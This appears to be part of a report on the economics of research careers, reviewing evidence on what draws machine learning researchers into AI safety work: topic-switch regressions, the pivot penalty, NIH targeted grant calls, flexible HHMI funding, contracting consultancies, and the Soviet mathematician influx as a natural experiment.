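Status is the author's average percentile rank for publications in earlier years, on a scale from 0 to 1. The controls are current output, years without papers and time spent in the current subfield. The squared terms let the odds rise and then fall. If β₂ is negative, the odds peak at an age of −β₁/(2β₂). Similarly, if β₄ is negative, they peak at a status of −β₃/(2β₄). The status coefficients are 1.083 and −0.658, so the peak is at 1.083 / (2 × 0.658) = 0.82, the 82nd percentile. The peak for age is 31.8.

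Lu and colleagues' supplement defines age as the number of years since an author's first publication, so someone who first published at 25 would reach the peak of 31.8 at about 57. The fitted odds of moving climb for three decades. At the peak they are about 2.3 times as high as at five years, and 17% higher than at 20 years. The paper concludes that the people who move are "mid-career, moderately established researchers," while the young stay where they trained and the old do not retool. That would be a natural reading if 31.8 were an age counted from birth.

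The regression may also miscount who stayed. According to the supplement, the outcome is 1 when an author's label changes from non-AI to AI and 0 otherwise, and nothing indicates that Lu and colleagues removed authors who were already in AI. Those authors cannot move in, but they would count as people who did not. Suppose, using invented figures, that 600 of 1,000 junior researchers and 300 of 1,000 senior ones are already in AI, and that 10% of the rest in each group move in. Then 40 juniors and 70 seniors move, and the measured rates are 4% and 7%, even though juniors and seniors outside AI are equally likely to move. Since AI has grown so much, younger researchers are more likely to have started there, so this error could account for a good part of the apparent effect of age.

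The age curve also holds time in the current subfield constant, and in real careers the two usually advance together. Each further active year in the same subfield lowers the log odds by 0.193, whereas an additional year of age raises them by at most 0.073. A systems researcher who publishes every year and never changes label therefore has lower predicted odds each year from the start, and after ten years they have dropped to about a quarter of their first value. (Some of that decline may arise only because the keenest leave first.)

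The status peak is almost flat, with odds at the 82nd percentile 7% higher than at the median and 2% higher than at the top. When Lu and colleagues ranked authors by citations instead, the linear and squared coefficients became 0.490 and −0.150, and the same formula puts the peak at 1.63, above the maximum possible rank of 1. The odds therefore rise across the whole possible range, although they treat the result as another inverted U because the squared term is negative and statistically significant.

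Authors with some standing move into AI more often than authors with little, and those who have spent many years in one subfield tend to stay there. I would put little weight on the age result until someone reruns the regression only on authors outside AI. Together, the predictors are little help in predicting what any one person will do (pseudo-R² of 0.044, where 0 means no help). None of these moves is from machine learning to safety. The classification puts adversarial robustness and explainable AI under AI, along with computer vision, so a vision researcher who took up either would keep the same label.

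### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far each new paper lay from its author's earlier work. They began with the journals that the author's papers of the previous three years had cited, and counted the citations to each. They did the same for the new paper, which gave two lists of numbers, u and v. The pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists:

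pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

u · v is the sum of the products of the two counts for each journal, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in u. For example, an author's recent papers might have cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, while a new paper cites B 12 times and an unfamiliar journal, C, 16 times. Then u · v is 40 × 12 = 480, |u| is 50 and |v| is 20, so the pivot size is 1 − 480/1,000 = 0.52. The pivot size would be 0 if the new paper had cited A and B in the old proportions, and 1 if it had cited only unfamiliar journals. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivot sizes.

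A paper counted as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million American patents from 1980 to 2015, those that made larger pivots were less likely to be hits, a pattern called the pivot penalty. In a straight-line fit to 1.3 million papers from 2010, the chance of a hit falls from 9.1% with no pivot to 2.2% with a complete one. On average, the papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the norm for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. The slope was negative in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields and 91.3% of 127 patent classes, and in most of them it has become steeper over time.

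Published papers understate the difficulty of changing topic because work far from an author's expertise is harder to publish. Of 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots became published papers within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest.

#### Comparing authors with themselves

People who make large pivots may be less successful scientists to begin with, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author. In a sample of 3.7 million observations from 2005 to 2010, the hit rate was 7.5 percentage points lower for a complete pivot than for no pivot across all authors, but 4.1 points lower within authors. Differences between people therefore accounted for nearly half of the raw penalty. Among papers by the same author in the same journal, the penalty was still 3.1 points, so weaker journals explain some of the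 penalty but not most of it.

Early-career researchers do not clearly face a smaller penalty for changing topic. Across authors, the penalty was slightly steeper for those with longer careers. But among authors who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, it was 5.0 points for those one to three years into their careers and 3.1 points for those with ten years or more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

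Even comparing papers by the same author doesn't show why the author pivoted for one and not another. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which give researchers who have built on the retracted paper an outside reason to change topic. They compared 18,505 researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice, excluding its own authors, with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the average pivot size of the first group rose by 0.037 relative to the second, and its hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points.

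If a retraction reduced impact only by making people pivot, dividing the drop in impact by the increase in pivoting would give the effect of a complete pivot, a loss of about 19 percentage points. That is more than four times the estimate from comparing papers by the same author. The most likely explanation is that the assumption is wrong. A retraction also devalues what the researcher knows, which could lower the impact of their next paper even if it stayed on the same topic.

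A smaller test in psychology strengthens this suspicion. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited studies that failed to replicate in a large 2015 project. The same division implies that a complete pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so this result may be due to chance as much as to the assumption. The retractions are good evidence that researchers do worse after work behind their topic is discredited, but only weak evidence of how much of that loss comes from how far they then move.

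#### The pull of COVID-19

Unlike a retraction, which pushes people away from a topic, the pandemic drew people to one, as safety is supposed to do. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 whose titles or abstracts concerned COVID-19. They scored each paper by how often its journal had produced hits in the previous two decades, because citations had had little time to build up.

In 82% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 had longer careers on average than their colleagues, and in 83% their earlier work was cited more. They worked in larger teams, with about 1.5 more co-authors than was usual in their field, and more of those co-authors were new to them. They were less likely to acknowledge a grant, probably because existing grants paid for other things.

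The penalty also appeared among COVID-19 papers. It appeared in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and with and without a grant. Papers with larger teams or new co-authors had higher impact overall, but still showed the penalty. It was less uniform across fields than usual, with a negative slope in only 59.5% of the 111 fields with enough COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers that year. Some fields had as few as 20 COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference is probably noise. Journals may also have been eager for work on the pandemic from almost anyone.

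Hill and colleagues do not treat the pandemic as a natural experiment, because it reached all of science at once and left no unaffected group to compare against. Anyone trying to measure the effect of ChatGPT's release on machine learning researchers would have the same problem.

#### Objections

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the working paper. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised the paper's data and broad applicability but thought it explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The evaluator also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain the results.

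Hill and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but the supplement to the final article addresses much of the criticism. The penalty persists when they measure distance with 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals. It is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition is unlikely to explain it, at least within a decade. The comparison within journals partly answers the point about journal preferences.

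The objection about benefits is harder to answer. Papers with large pivots more often cite sources that rarely appear together, a common sign of novelty. Citations to that one paper don't measure whether the author learned something useful for later work, or whether the public gained from having more people on a neglected problem.

### What a move into safety might cost

Researchers who move to the same topic can differ greatly in how far they have moved. Hill and colleagues give three examples from the pandemic. A researcher who had modelled crime patterns and then wrote about forecasting the spread of COVID-19 had a pivot size of 0.95. One who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines and turned to a coronavirus vaccine had 0.51, and one who already studied coronaviruses and bat viruses had 0.18. Someone who has worked on the robustness of image classifiers and takes up alignment is probably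 closer to the third case, because much of the reading, the methods and the conferences would stay the same. A theorist who had never trained a model would have to make a larger change.

These distances would be hard to quantify because the measure works poorly in computer science. The database treats each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal, so a machine learning researcher who cited the 2019 NeurIPS proceedings and now cites those of 2022 will seem to have pivoted even if their topic is the same. The penalty did not appear in ten fields. The three largest were computing fields, including distributed computing and computer hardware, and Hill and colleagues suspect that the way the database treats proceedings is the reason. Larger computing fields show the usual penalty. Measuring by field instead could miss real changes of topic, since a move from robustness to alignment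 might not cross a field boundary.

When scientists enter a new field, out of 22 broad ones, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate this rise with a fall in the hit rate of about 2 percentage points, or 40%, but they are comparing different people. Comparisons between papers by the same person imply a fall of about 1 point for the same rise in pivot size. Most moves from machine learning into safety are surely shorter than a move between broad fields, so the typical fall in hit rate may well be under 1 point.

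The penalty may not last, either. Hill and colleagues mainly compare a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so a researcher who stays in safety will soon be making small pivots again. Their data show a penalty for the first papers after a change of topic, but not whether it persists in later ones. The gains in *Become a better you* suggest that at least some people who change direction and stay end up better cited than before.

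A growing topic could also cancel the penalty. If moving lowers the chance of a hit paper by 1 percentage point from a base of 5%, the move breaks even in a topic where comparable papers are hits 6% of the time. The number of safety papers at the three leading machine learning conferences rose fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, so researchers who arrived early had many later papers that could cite them. Those who arrive now have more competitors and no guarantee of similar growth. The nearest precedent is the rise of deep learning after 2012, when Bao and colleagues' study of ICML and NeurIPS authors found that citations suffered for the researchers who stayed closest to their earlier work. That result depended on what happened to the researchers who dropped out of the data, but it is a reason to doubt that the general penalty applies in full to a field in upheaval.

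Many people who take up safety would not count any of this as a loss that matters to them. They may want to reduce a risk, or to get a job at a company or government institute where publishing matters little. Hill and colleagues also looked at whether patents cited a paper and how the share price of a patent's owner responded to the patent. Those are broader measures of use, but neither would capture a test for dangerous capabilities that a laboratory adopts internally. Citations probably matter most to doctoral students and junior academics who still need a university post, and even a temporary fall could deter them.

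### Why none of this identifies a cause

Each of these studies began with publication records, which contain almost nothing about why a person changed topic. Even events that reached everyone are hard to detect in Lu and colleagues' model, because the year effects absorb anything that changed the odds of changing topic for all authors at once. Lu and colleagues write of AI's "gravitational pull," but their data would look much the same if universities had stopped hiring in systems and theory.

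*Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024) found that scholars were more likely to start on a new topic when more of their earlier collaborators were already active in it. As with the divide between safety and ethics, the collaborators may have persuaded them or may already have shared their interest, and the paper describes the two mechanisms as intertwined. A machine learning researcher with three co-authors in safety is probably more likely to switch than one with none, but a funder can't tell from this whether introducing the second researcher to three safety researchers would make a switch more likely.

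The retraction study is the exception because it starts from an event that affected some researchers but not others like them. It shows that such an event can change what people work on, but only slightly. The 0.037 shift in pivot size is less than a fifth of the change associated with entering a new broad field.

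## What it takes to move a researcher with money

The best evidence on how far grants move researchers to new topics comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Most NIH applicants propose whatever they like and compete in large open rounds. The agency also issues requests for applications, which are one-off calls for work on a stated subject with money set aside for it. Myers (2020) used these calls in *The Elasticity of Science* to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual topics.

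### The price of one step

NIH staff told Myers that they often use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for particular subjects, though a call rarely covers only one. For example, a Zika vaccine appeared in a call for countermeasures against a range of pathogens. AI safety funders also look for neglected topics, so the calls are a fair comparison. But if the NIH offers the most money for the least popular subjects, money will seem to move researchers less than it does.

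To measure how far a call lay from a scientist's past work, Myers compared the call's text with the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, which finds related articles. The similarity of documents a and b is a sum over topics j:

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j))

Here f(j) is how often topic j occurs in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) grows with how often it occurs in document x. Multiplying the two weights gives a factor of 1/f(j), so a shared topic that is 100 times rarer counts 100 times as much.

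He then paired roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the calls they could have entered, which made 20.2 million pairs. Scientists applied in about 5.5 of every 10,000 pairs, or some 11,000 times. The model of who applies is:

apply = F(similarity) + G(purse) + δ × (expected rivals) + γX + error

The purse is the total set aside for the call, and X covers other features, such as the year and the NIH institute. A bigger purse also attracts more rivals, which makes the call less appealing. Myers could not observe how many rivals a scientist expected, so he predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the purse and their similarity to the call, then added up the predictions for everyone else. This works only if a rival's similarity to the call affects a scientist's decision solely through the chance that the rival applies. In one version of the model, allowing for rivals raised the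 estimated effect of money on applying by about 70%.

In that version, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity added 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, about 4.3 times the 4.1 added by a one-standard-deviation increase in the purse. With other measures of similarity, the ratio ranged from 3.2 to 5.6.

A standard deviation is a fairly small step. In Myers's example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The average next project might be a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, while a project one standard deviation closer to that work might be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. Myers estimates that the virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to be as willing to take the DNA vaccine project as the dengue trial.

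The average first-year award among the grants he compared was about $400,000, so a fourfold increase means $1.6 million, or $1.2 million extra. The abstract of his 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that the move takes substantial funding.

Because the increase is in expected funding, a funder can offer a better chance of winning in place of some of the money. A scientist with a one-in-five chance of $400,000 has an expected $80,000. A guaranteed $320,000 would quadruple that, even though the grant is smaller. If applicants care only about the average payoff, a funder that makes firm offers to particular researchers might therefore move them without paying for projects four times the usual size.

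A logarithmic version of the model gives a price of the same order of magnitude. If a scientist's similarity to a call halves, the purse must be about 2.9 times as large (2^(10.9/6.99)) to keep the chance of applying the same. The estimated effect of similarity, 10.9, is imprecise, with a standard error nearly 40% of its size.

The NIH paid far less than these prices. First-year awards under the calls were about 8% larger than comparable open awards, or 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. (Dinerstein's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (2019), a summary of the 2018 draft, puts the figure at about 65%.) If moving a scientist one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase, a 22% premium is enough for about a seventh of a standard deviation. Most of the scientists who answered the calls were probably already close to the subject. The American Economic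 Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) supports this reading, reporting that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

### Who answers a call

Myers concludes that targeted grants may be good value despite the high price of moving people, because more productive scientists pursue them, which may more than offset the extra cost. The draft had found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

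Applicants to calls and to open rounds had similar records beforehand, averaging 17.3 and 17.5 papers as first or last author. After the funding decision, applicants to calls published an average of 10.3 such papers and applicants to open rounds published 9.0, in journals of about the same standing. Myers also estimated the effect of winning, using an instrumental variable, which changes the chance of winning but should not affect later papers in any other way. With the fullest set of controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average standing of the journals winners published in by about 7%.

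A funder who only wants more papers on a subject has little reason to care whether the call changed researchers' direction or just found productive people already working on nearby topics. But in the second case, the call would have caused few topic switches.

The moves that did happen may not have lasted. According to Dinerstein, the 2018 draft found that many researchers went back to their main interests once the award ended. This is weak evidence, since it is a second-hand account of an unfinished paper, but one would expect people who moved for the money to go back.

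Moving a researcher could well cost less in machine learning. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas most moves from machine learning into safety would need little new equipment. The NIH estimates also come mainly from established scientists, who have more to give up than doctoral students. But machine learning researchers may have well-paid alternatives in industry, and anyone who expects a pivot penalty may want compensation for it. The fourfold figure suggests that even short moves can be expensive, but it is not a reliable estimate of what safety funders would have to pay.

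### Money with no topic attached

A grant that leaves the topic open might also lead researchers to move if they have ideas they cannot afford to try. Myers and Tham tested this with a hypothetical grant in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They emailed 131,672 people at about 150 large American research institutions, and 4,388 (3.3%) completed the survey, including 4,175 professors who did research.

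Each professor read about a grant that could pay for any research, with a random size from $100,000 to $2 million and a random length from two to ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make. Enlarging current projects was the most popular (61%), followed by taking more risk (53%), working faster (36%), pursuing projects less related to their current work (33%) and improving accuracy (17%).

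Larger grants made professors slightly less likely to choose projects further from their current work. The estimated effect was −0.016 per unit of the natural logarithm of grant size, so going from $100,000 to $2 million lowered the probability by 0.016 × ln 20, or 4.8 percentage points. The same increase raised the probability of enlarging current projects by 7.8 points. Only the second result clearly survives a correction for testing ten hypotheses. Grant length had no detectable effect on whether professors chose projects further from their current work.

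Big grants may still pay for more exploration than small ones. Each professor had to pick exactly two changes, so the answers show their priorities, not how much they would spend on each. Someone with $2 million could spend a smaller share on new topics than someone with $100,000 and still spend far more on them. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects may depend on scarce inputs, such as the right postdoctoral researcher, which would make extra money easier to use on existing work.

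Myers and Tham also asked how much money the professors would give up for a longer grant. The average was about $57,000 for each extra year. Their model implies that a professor would be equally happy with $500,000 over three years or about $405,000 over six. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Changing a grant by a realistic amount, 15% to 30%, moved any of the five choices by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the recipients then do, which fits the evidence from the NIH calls. An outside researcher quoted in Nature suggested that the effects are small because changing one grant leaves most of a scientist's incentives as they were.

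Each professor was shown a randomly chosen grant, so differences in their answers are good evidence of how the grants affected their plans. The survey also captures plans for research that would fail and never reach a journal. But a professor gives up nothing by ticking "less related" and may not follow through. The respondents' reported salaries mostly matched public records, which suggests that they answered carefully, though it doesn't show that they would do what they said.

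### What researchers say moved them

A list of five options can also leave out the real reason for a change. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers about changes between winning a grant and publishing the results. Almost all mentioned serendipity, and several said it came from a failure. Some described malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them to COVID-19 work. Others stressed collaborators, who brought chance meetings and new data and skills.

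Many of those who had changed direction said their funding gave them protected space to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which reach only the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. In these accounts, money mattered mostly because it allowed a change that something else had prompted. Coburn advises funders who want to redirect research not only to target money at a problem but also, for instance, to tolerate failure and support collaboration.

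Recollections like these help identify causes that a panel should record, but they are much weaker evidence of how often each cause operates. People remember a lucky result that changed their career better than one that led nowhere, and those who had the same luck but did not change direction have no change to recount. With 21 people and no comparison group, the interviews cannot show whether flexible funding leads more people to change or whether people inclined to change seek it out.

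### Time and freedom in practice

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private research charity, has long offered the kind of flexible funding that Coburn's interviewees valued. It appoints scientists for about five years at a time, lets them change projects freely, and funds those it drops for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specified project. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with similar scientists who relied on the NIH.

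They had no records of near-miss applicants, so they started from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. These were strong scientists, but the Hughes investigators were stronger. Before appointment they averaged 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated p, each person's chance of a Hughes appointment, from their highly cited papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other traits. To represent people like the Hughes investigators, each prize winner received a weight of

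p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The study left out four Hughes investigators because no prize winner had a comparable record, and 45 prize winners because they had almost no chance of appointment. That left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. The preferred estimates used similar weights and compared changes over time, much as a fixed-effects model does.

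Before weighting, the Hughes investigators produced about 108% more papers in the most-cited 5% than the prize winners. The preferred estimate, after weighting, was 55%, so about half of the gap came from differences between the people in the two groups. For the most-cited 1%, weighting reduced the difference from 162% to 97%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

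Their topics changed less. Azoulay and colleagues measured what share of the subject keywords on a scientist's later papers had also appeared on the earlier ones. The average was 8.5% for Hughes investigators and 10.4% for prize winners. They describe the adjusted difference as a fall of about 10%, though their coefficients seem to imply nearer 20%. In both groups, more than 89% of the later keywords were new, so most of the change would have happened without the appointment. The keywords are also very specific, so new ones need not mean a new field.

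The two groups' output stayed similar for about three years after the appointments and diverged only in the fourth or fifth year. Some of the eight current and former investigators the researchers spoke to said they had waited for their first renewal before branching out. If safety grants work in a similar way, an evaluation after two years would miss most of their effect.

It is less certain that freedom caused the difference. The selection panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, and the appointments brought more money and prestige as well as more time. Per dollar, the investigators did not publish more than NIH-funded researchers. The institute also did not steer anyone towards a particular subject, so a machine learning researcher given the same freedom might be as likely to leave AI safety as to enter it.

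### Hiring firms instead

A funder who wants safety research done could hire firms instead of persuading individuals to change career. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), which Coefficient Giving funded, looked at this option and identified 403 consultancies that offered machine learning services. From staff profiles on LinkedIn, it estimated that these firms employed about 1,100 people with strong research skills, with a plausible range of about 250 to 3,200.

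The team approached 97 companies, 57 of them from outside that list, about a two-month engagement starting with a three-day trial. It reached 47 of the 97 and received 20 applications. Twelve applicants dropped out or were turned down. The other eight spent the trial extending a method for unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. Three earned a full recommendation for technical safety work, each with a score above 90%, two earned a conditional one, and three earned none.

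About a fifth of the companies the team approached applied, or 43% of those it reached. That is a good response to an unusual offer, and the results show that some outside firms can do demanding safety engineering. We can't estimate from this how the response rate varies with pay, because the team didn't randomly vary the amount it offered. The firms set their own prices, which ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two did the trial for free, perhaps hoping for further work.

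Schons and colleagues also found that even very capable firms wanted someone outside the firm, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and be responsible for the research direction. Contracts can therefore supply people to work on a safety project more easily than people to lead one. Small firms were often short of staff, and large ones had minimum contract sizes.

A consultant who spends two months on unlearning and then returns to a bank's forecasting system has done AI safety work without making a topic switch. A panel of papers and employers would probably not record this work, since the employer stays the same and many contracts produce no paper. Measuring the effect of this kind of spending would require the firms' project records. The case for the spending rests on the work done during the contract, although a few consultants may stay in AI safety.

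### Relabelled work and moves that end with the grant

Targeted money also gives researchers a reason to relabel their work. Someone who studies how noise affects image classifiers can present the same experiments to a safety funder as a way to make AI dependable, and carry on as before. The funder may still be glad to have paid for the experiments if the work is useful.

Part of the NIH data is consistent with this. Myers compared the distance that a call seemed to require of each applicant with the distance between the applicant's proposal and past papers. The two did not match one for one, as they would have if scientists had moved exactly as far as the calls required. Some applicants may have interpreted a distant call to suit the work they already did. That could be relabelling or a sensible compromise between the call and the applicant's skills, and we can't tell which from a similarity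 score.

A researcher panel could help by recording two things about every paper: whether it is about safety, and how far it lies from the author's own earlier work. The pivot size that Hill and colleagues used would do for the second, with some repair for conference proceedings. The main possibilities would then look roughly like this:

| What the grant did | Safety papers during the grant | Distance from the author's earlier work | Safety papers after the grant |
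|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a lasting switch | Rise | Rises, then falls as the new topic becomes familiar | Continue |
| Paid for a temporary move | Rise | Rises, then rises again on the return | Stop |
| Led to relabelling | Rise | Stays at its usual level | Depend on who pays next |
| Funded someone already moving | Rise | Often rises before the grant | Continue |

The first and last rows are hard to tell apart without a comparison group, because prior inclination may not show in a researcher's earlier papers. The relabelling row is unreliable for a different reason: a real move from robustness to alignment can be so small that the distance hardly changes. Someone who knows the field could then read a sample of papers from before and after the grant, without knowing which authors had funding or when. Hiding the introductions would also help, since relabelling is easiest there. If the readers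 cannot tell the later experiments from the earlier ones, the researcher has probably changed only the wording.

To find out from publications whether a move lasts, a study has to follow researchers past the last papers from their grants. Suppose a two-year grant ends in December 2025 and its last papers appear in 2027. A panel that stops in 2027 will show the recipient working on safety in every year since the grant began, even if they went back to computer vision in January 2026. Publications from 2028 onward would show whether they stayed in safety. First drafts and job records could show this earlier.

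A researcher who wins a second safety grant has stayed in the field, but might have left without it. Almost all research depends on funding, so continuing without any is too strict a test of whether the switch was real. A fairer test is whether the researcher keeps looking for ways to do safety work when the original funding ends.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 may have created such a test. Its grantees lost any prospect of renewal for reasons unrelated to their research. The machine learning researchers among them could be compared with those who had similar grants from other safety funders at the time. ChatGPT came out that same month, but both groups experienced its release. If the FTX grantees left safety more often over the following years, that would suggest that continued money had been keeping people in the field. If they stayed at the same rate, their interest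 could have outlasted the grant, or other funders could have stepped in. The funding acknowledgements in their later papers would help distinguish between these explanations.

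## How individual researchers respond to events and arguments

Like the pandemic, ChatGPT reached every researcher at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. A researcher panel does not solve this, because the year effects, λₜ, absorb any response that researchers shared, along with their response to the new safety institutes and other news in 2023. Dropping the year effects would be worse, because the estimated effect of ChatGPT would then include all of these responses.

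### More exposed and less exposed researchers

A panel can still estimate whether an event moved some researchers more than others. The usual regression is:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + λₜ + θ(Eᵢ × Pₜ) + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

This is the earlier fixed-effects model with a new term in place of the fellowship term. As before, yᵢₜ is the share of a researcher's papers on safety. Eᵢ is the researcher's exposure to the event, from 0 to 1, and Pₜ is 1 from 2023 onwards and 0 before. The number to estimate is θ, the extra rise in the safety share for a fully exposed researcher compared with an unexposed one.

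Suppose that language researchers have an exposure of 1 and vision researchers 0, and that without ChatGPT neither group would have changed. (All of these figures are invented.) Between 2022 and 2024, the safety share rises from 2% to 12% in both groups. Then:

θ = (12 − 2) − (12 − 2) = 0

If ChatGPT raised every researcher's safety share by 10 percentage points, the estimate, θ, would be zero. If it instead raised the share from 2% to 14% for language researchers and from 2% to 10% for vision researchers, θ would be 4 points, the difference between the true effects of 12 and 8. A zero estimate therefore means only that language researchers, the more exposed group, did not respond more strongly than vision researchers.

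Exposure has to be measured from researchers' work before the event, because what they worked on in 2023 may already be a response to it. One possible measure is the share of a researcher's papers from 2019 to 2021 that were about language models. This fits the later direction of safety research. Silva found that as the field turned to chat models, attacks, defences and related work rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while work on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%. The early shares are unreliable because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, had 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, even though its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

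Another candidate is how closely a researcher's earlier abstracts resemble safety papers from the same years. With either measure, θ would mix the influence of an event with other factors that affect moves into safety. Someone who already trained language models probably paid more attention to ChatGPT, but also had less to learn before starting on safety. People whose work was close to safety may already have been growing more interested in it, and the baseline aᵢ would not remove that trend.

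The comparison also requires a group that was actually less exposed. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on "large language models" at ACL, the main conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect a change in vocabulary. But the topic also reached the all-time top ten at CVPR, a computer vision conference that had no such papers before 2020. If vision researchers responded to ChatGPT nearly as much as language researchers did, θ will be small even if both groups responded strongly.

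The two groups may also have been drifting apart already. Researchers interviewed for an oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025) recall that BERT, a language model Google released in October 2018, broke performance records and led many of them to study how it worked, so language research was changing quickly four years before ChatGPT. Estimating θ separately for each year, as Yan and Ni did for professors who moved, would help to reveal such a drift. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* reports a similar early change in unemployment risk, which began to rise in the occupations most exposed to AI in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and levelled off afterwards. Someone who compared only the averages before and after the release could have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT started the rise.

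No published study appears to have run this regression for moves into safety. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* comes closest. It follows authors across two periods, but ChatGPT was released almost two years into the second, and the authors were all established language researchers, so there is no less exposed group to compare them with.

### When Soviet mathematicians arrived

Exposure is easier to measure when an event clearly affects some fields and not others. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) uses the unexpected arrival of Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for games consoles that people soon hacked for other uses, to study changes of topic among researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. A larger event of this kind affected mathematics in the early 1990s.

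After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated, and around a third of them settled in the United States. They were concentrated in certain fields. Differential equations accounted for almost 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only about 5% of American ones. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) asked whether American mathematicians moved towards the newcomers' subjects or away from them.

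Borjas and Doran divided mathematics into "Soviet-style" fields, the ten with the most Soviet papers between 1984 and 1989, and the rest. A mathematician was exposed if their first paper, which they treat as the dissertation, was in one of the ten. Nobody choosing a dissertation topic in 1980 could have foreseen the influx, so mathematicians did not choose their exposure in response to it. The regression is the same as the one above, except that each row is a later paper instead of a year, and the outcome is whether it falls on the other side of the divide from the dissertation. The regression covers 34,318 Americans who first published before 1992.

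In the 1980s, researchers with dissertations in Soviet-style fields had a 30% to 35% chance of writing any given later paper in another field. By 2005 the chance was about 50%. For researchers who had started in other fields, the chance of writing in a Soviet-style field stayed at roughly 20%. The regression estimate of the extra movement out of Soviet-style fields is 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.6.

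Borjas and Doran interpret this as evidence of crowding. Newcomers bring ideas, which should make a field more attractive, but they also compete for jobs and attention. In their model, the influx changes how productive work in Soviet-style fields (S) is, relative to work in other fields (A), by:

(v − 1/σ)(m_S − m_A)

Here v is the strength of the benefit from new ideas within a field, σ is how easily work in one field substitutes for work in another, and m_S and m_A are the percentage increases in the number of mathematicians in each group. Since changing fields is hard, people should leave the Soviet-style fields only if the harm from competition clearly exceeds the benefit from new ideas. This expression leaves out any benefit the émigrés brought equally to all of mathematics, just as θ leaves out any shared response to ChatGPT.

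#### How much of the shift was due to the émigrés

The 12-point shift among American mathematicians may include a change in fashion unrelated to migration. To check, Borjas and Doran compared them with mathematicians from the rest of the world, excluding the Soviet Union. Foreign mathematicians with Soviet-style dissertations also moved away from those topics after 1992, by 9.4 points. The American shift was only 3.1 points larger, so about three-quarters of it was matched abroad.

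The 3.1-point difference is only part of the effect, because other countries received émigrés too. Weighted by their earlier output, émigrés increased the supply of mathematicians by 3.4% in the United States and 2.0% elsewhere. If the 1.4-point difference in supply caused the 3.1-point difference in movement, each 1% of extra supply caused about 2.2 points of movement, and the full American influx caused 7.5. This estimate assumes that the worldwide trend was equally strong everywhere and that the effect is proportional to supply. It still suggests that the comparison within the United States overstated the effect by more than half. A study of ChatGPT couldn't include this check, because ChatGPT reached almost everywhere.

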